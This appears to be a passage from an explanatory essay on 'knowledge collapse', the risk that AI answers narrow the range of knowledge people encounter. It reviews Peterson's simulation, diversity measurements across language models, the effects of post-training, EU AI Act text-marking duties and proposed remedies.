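The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and, according to the European Commission's press release *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), on 2 December for those already on the market. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has already explained how it will mark text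 from its Claude models.

These marks could help with the problem Druck and Smith found, because a company should be able to recognise its own mark and keep its system's articles out of the results. But the law aims to prevent deception, and none of its four transparency duties requires anyone to filter training data or search results. Websites that merely host AI text have no duty to preserve the marks, though the European Commission encourages them to. AI text from before the marking duty began will often have no mark.

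A separate duty to tell readers that text is AI-generated covers only publications on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. These limits make sense for a rule meant to prevent deception, but a reviewed article can still repeat the AI's narrow selection.

Even perfect marking would miss articles that people write themselves using AI answers. Druck and Smith give the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes her own article about them. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, even though its list of films came from the AI. To add a film that the AI left out, she would have to consult another source, such as an old review or a critic who had seen it.

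## Making AI answers represent the full range of knowledge

Peterson's remaining condition is that AI answers represent the full range of knowledge as well as possible. He gives the example of a user who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer isn't made up, but it leaves out the views of economists who put more weight on, say, supply shocks or government spending, so the user has no reason to suspect that economists disagree.

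Peterson thinks such omissions may matter more than hallucination, in which a language model presents invented facts as real. A reader who doubts a date can look it up and correct it. But many questions have no single answer to look up, and a reply that is accurate but narrow gives the reader no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

### How far AI answers need to reach

In the simulation, the cutoff represents how much of the range of knowledge the AI covers. Peterson tried values from 0.25 to 2 standard deviations. At 0.25, the AI gives only the most obvious view and the harm is large, though smaller when AI samples are only slightly cheaper than full ones. At 2, the AI leaves out only very rare ideas and the harm is minimal.

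The extreme case in which everyone buys only AI samples helps to explain the difference. These figures, which are not Peterson's, assume a normal curve and ignore generations and smoothing:

| Cutoff | Share of knowledge within reach | Variance kept | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 2% | 0.75 |
| 0.75 (default) | 55% | 17% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 68% | 29% | 0.42 |
| 1.5 | 87% | 55% | 0.26 |
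| 2 | 95% | 77% | 0.15 |

The main advantage of this safeguard is that it works even if people don't change their habits. A reader who never opens a book would still get most of the range of knowledge, and a few developers could improve answers for everyone who uses their systems.

Harm can still build up over generations. If everyone relied on AI samples with a cutoff of 2, and each generation inherited only the spread of those samples, about 10% of the original variance would remain after nine generations. Full samples and smoothing presumably keep the harm small in Peterson's runs.

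### Four standards that conflict

In the simulation, the true curve settles how often each piece of knowledge should appear. Real developers have no such curve, so they need some other standard. Peterson defines four, and a request for a list of languages shows how they differ:

| Standard | Requirement | Effect on a list of languages |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Each of n possible items has the same chance, 1/n | A language with fifty speakers appears as often as Mandarin |
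| Minimal | Every item has a chance above zero | Any language could appear, however rarely |
| Task-based | An item's chance is proportional to a weight that suits the task | Languages might appear in proportion to their living speakers |
| Group-proportional | A group's chance is proportional to its weight, such as its share of the population | Users of sign languages get their share of mentions |

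A developer can't meet all of these standards at once. Weighting languages by their number of living speakers gives an extinct language no chance of appearing, which violates the minimal standard and doesn't meet a historian's needs. Someone trying to save endangered languages might want to give small ones extra weight. Peterson considers the uniform standard unreasonable for many real uses.

He asked two small models, Phi-2 and Llama2-13b, to list twenty languages, 100 times each. Italian, with about 68 million speakers, came up 508 times, so some lists must have repeated it. Sign languages, with about 72 million users, came up once. That is a serious omission by the group-proportional standard, but those users are divided among more than 300 sign languages, most of which would have a weak claim to a top-twenty place. Mentions of spoken languages didn't match speaker numbers either. Tamil,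 with 87 million speakers, came up only 58 times.

Developers also have to choose between variety within an answer and variety across answers. When people ask about inflation, a chatbot could tell each of them about one randomly chosen school of thought, and the public as a whole would then hear about all of them. Or it could give everyone the same survey of the main schools. Each reader would be better informed, but no one would hear about a school left out of the survey.

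### Asking for diversity in 2024

Peterson also tested whether users could get a wider range by changing the question. In 2024 he asked four models of the time what human well-being depends on, using five different prompts. He matched the philosophers and traditions they named to a reference list of 2,693 entries, then calculated an evenness score, which would be 1 if every entry appeared equally often. These are averages for the models whose scores he published:

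| What the prompt asked for | Evenness |
|---|---|
| The view of philosophers | 0.55 |
| The view of "diverse" philosophers | 0.46 |
| As many diverse philosophers and traditions as possible | 0.48 |
| A list of twenty names | 0.53 |
| A list of up to twenty names from a given region | 0.86 |

Asking for diversity slightly lowered the scores. With GPT-3.5, answers to the plain question were as varied as 77 equally common names would be, and adding "diverse" to the question reduced that to 19.

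Naming a region made the answers much more varied, but a user has to know which region to name. The score also makes the method look better than it is, because Peterson pooled answers about 34 regions, and much of the variety came from his own list. Someone who asks only about China gets only Chinese philosophy.

Across all the prompts, the models mentioned Aristotle 4,779 times and the Persian philosopher Avicenna 83 times. Peterson also noticed that the models tended to name individual Western philosophers but reduce other traditions to general principles. If an answer gives only a principle, such as the importance of relationships, readers have no name to look up.

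### Whether newer models cover more

Researchers led from the University of Copenhagen have since run a much larger test, mostly on newer models. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests, such as for an essay, on each of 155 topics. The topics ranged from nuclear weapons to K-pop. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into about 70 million claims, and the researchers grouped claims that implied each other. They then calculated the effective number of different claims:

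D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that fall in group i. A model that produces 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000, and one that produces the same 1,000 but repeats a few of them more than the rest scores lower. Because small samples miss rare claims, Wright and colleagues also trimmed the samples so that each covered about the same estimated share of what its model could produce.

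GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an average score of 2,621. The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, or 18.7% more. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, when the correct figure is about 16%. The real gap is probably larger, because the search sample covered a smaller share of its full range than the models' samples did of theirs.

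Encouragingly, variety rose over time in every model family except Qwen, and GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, released a year earlier. Average scores were about 70% higher with retrieval than when models answered from memory. Druck and Smith's simulations suggest that this benefit could disappear if the retrieved pages came from the models' own answers.

Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and therefore repeat themselves. Their method counts false claims as well as true ones, so small models could also score higher because they make more mistakes. The same problem affects the comparison with Google, so a higher score isn't always an improvement.

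Retrieval added the most variety for general topics and topics about a few countries, including the United States, probably because the researchers searched Google from the US. It also tended to add more variety for countries whose topics had more varied search results.

They also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of eight countries, and the local ones more for none. This is partly expected because the researchers asked in English, but it means that someone who asks in English about another country's history will tend to get the English-language account.

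Wright and colleagues present the rise in variety as evidence against Peterson's forecast of knowledge collapse. It is good evidence against the idea that AI answers must keep getting narrower, and in his model it would amount to a higher cutoff. But the collapse he describes happens because people move from broad sources to narrower ones. If readers leave search for chatbots, they can lose variety even as chatbot answers become more varied. Wright and colleagues didn't observe anyone choosing between the two, so their results don't show whether this is happening.

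### Why the evidence on sameness disagrees

The results in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) are bleaker. The study covered more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions 50 times each, and software rated how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, while randomly paired answers to different questions scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

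Wright and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues' study as evidence that diversity isn't improving, but that study measured diversity only once and did not look for a trend. When Wright and colleagues applied a similar measure to their own data, most of the improvement over time disappeared. Software that scores how similar texts are can overlook differences in what they claim. For example, it gave a similarity score of 0.94 to two statements that contradicted each other, one calling Claude Shannon the father of information theory and the other denying it.

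The high similarity scores are also less striking against a better baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and 20% to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so there is still some sameness in the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% of the original answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

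But people might choose the river nearly as often, and neither team has a reliable human comparison. The count of separate claims is the better guide for Peterson's purposes, because he worries more about what people can learn from AI answers than about how alike those answers sound.

### Where answers narrow, and how to widen them

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then train it further to give helpful answers. This second stage, called post-training, seems to cause much of the narrowing in AI answers. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked eight families of models, before and after post-training, for the best solutions to climate change. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large post-trained models than in smaller models without post-training. Mentions of political and social change and of alternative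 economic systems became much rarer.

The prompts asked for one solution in one sentence, which left little room for alternatives, but the models without post-training still gave a wider range of solutions under the same limit. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, kept more of the original range, and asking general models to brainstorm first recovered some of it.

Rewording a request can spread answers more evenly across ideas without adding many new ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

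In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to cover many viewpoints in a single answer. They started with a list of reference viewpoints for each of thousands of social situations. Most of the model's reward depended on the share of those viewpoints it covered, and a smaller part depended on keeping its points distinct. Without the reward for distinct points, a model smaller than Qwen3-8B kept making its answers longer to raise its coverage.

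| Model and request | Coverage on the researchers' test (out of 100) | Score on an outside benchmark (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no explicit request for many viewpoints | 21.0 | Not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, explicit request | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, no explicit request | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4, explicit request | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The trained model gives broader answers without a special prompt, so users don't need to know what to ask for. The smaller gain on the outside benchmark is probably a better guide to how the model would perform elsewhere.

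The method has two drawbacks for Peterson's purposes. First, an AI model wrote the reference viewpoints, although people checked them, so the training can't reward a view that the AI overlooked. Second, the method aims to cover the "Overton window", the range of views that a society finds acceptable at a given time. That would work well for the inflation example, since all the main schools of economics are respectable, but it would do little for eccentric ideas.

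### Feedback, training data and the wish for one answer

Many developers train models on how people rate the models' answers. Peterson wants that process to consider representativeness, because people may by default prefer a simple answer to one that covers several perspectives. Later research supports him. *Verbalized Sampling* traces much of the narrowing to raters who favour familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer conventional answers over equally correct alternatives, and collecting more ratings doesn't remove the effect. Developers would therefore have to reward breadth directly, as Fu and colleagues did.

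Peterson fears that companies will train their models on whatever decent text is cheapest to collect. Social media posts are easy to gather, for example, but they leave out people who don't use social media. But he also sees a chance that companies with customers worldwide will seek out text in less common languages. He recommends encouraging varied training data and monitoring how varied the models' output is. The bias towards English-language accounts suggests that local-language sources would be a good place to start.

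Peterson wants students to consider how well an AI answer represents the range of possible answers, as well as whether it is true. A class could compare a chatbot's explanation of inflation with a textbook chapter on the main schools of economics. The comparison would also help with the problem in his prompt experiment, because students who know that other traditions exist can ask about them by name.

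One objection is that users often want a single clear answer. Someone fixing a leaking tap doesn't need a range of views, and a company whose chatbot always gave several would probably lose customers. Peter and colleagues add that variety isn't good in itself, because post-training also removes toxic and harmful views, and people disagree about which omissions are justified.

But people who want a single answer don't all want the same one. When Jiang and colleagues had 25 people compare each pair of answers to open-ended questions, the raters often disagreed about which was better. Automated scoring models, which developers use in training, matched average human ratings less well when the raters disagreed. A company that relied on such scores could easily give everyone the same answer when many would have preferred another.

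A short answer to a contested question can also direct readers to other views. A chatbot could reply that monetary policy is a leading explanation of inflation and add one sentence naming the main rival theories. Most readers would stop there, but those who wanted to know more could search for the theories by name.
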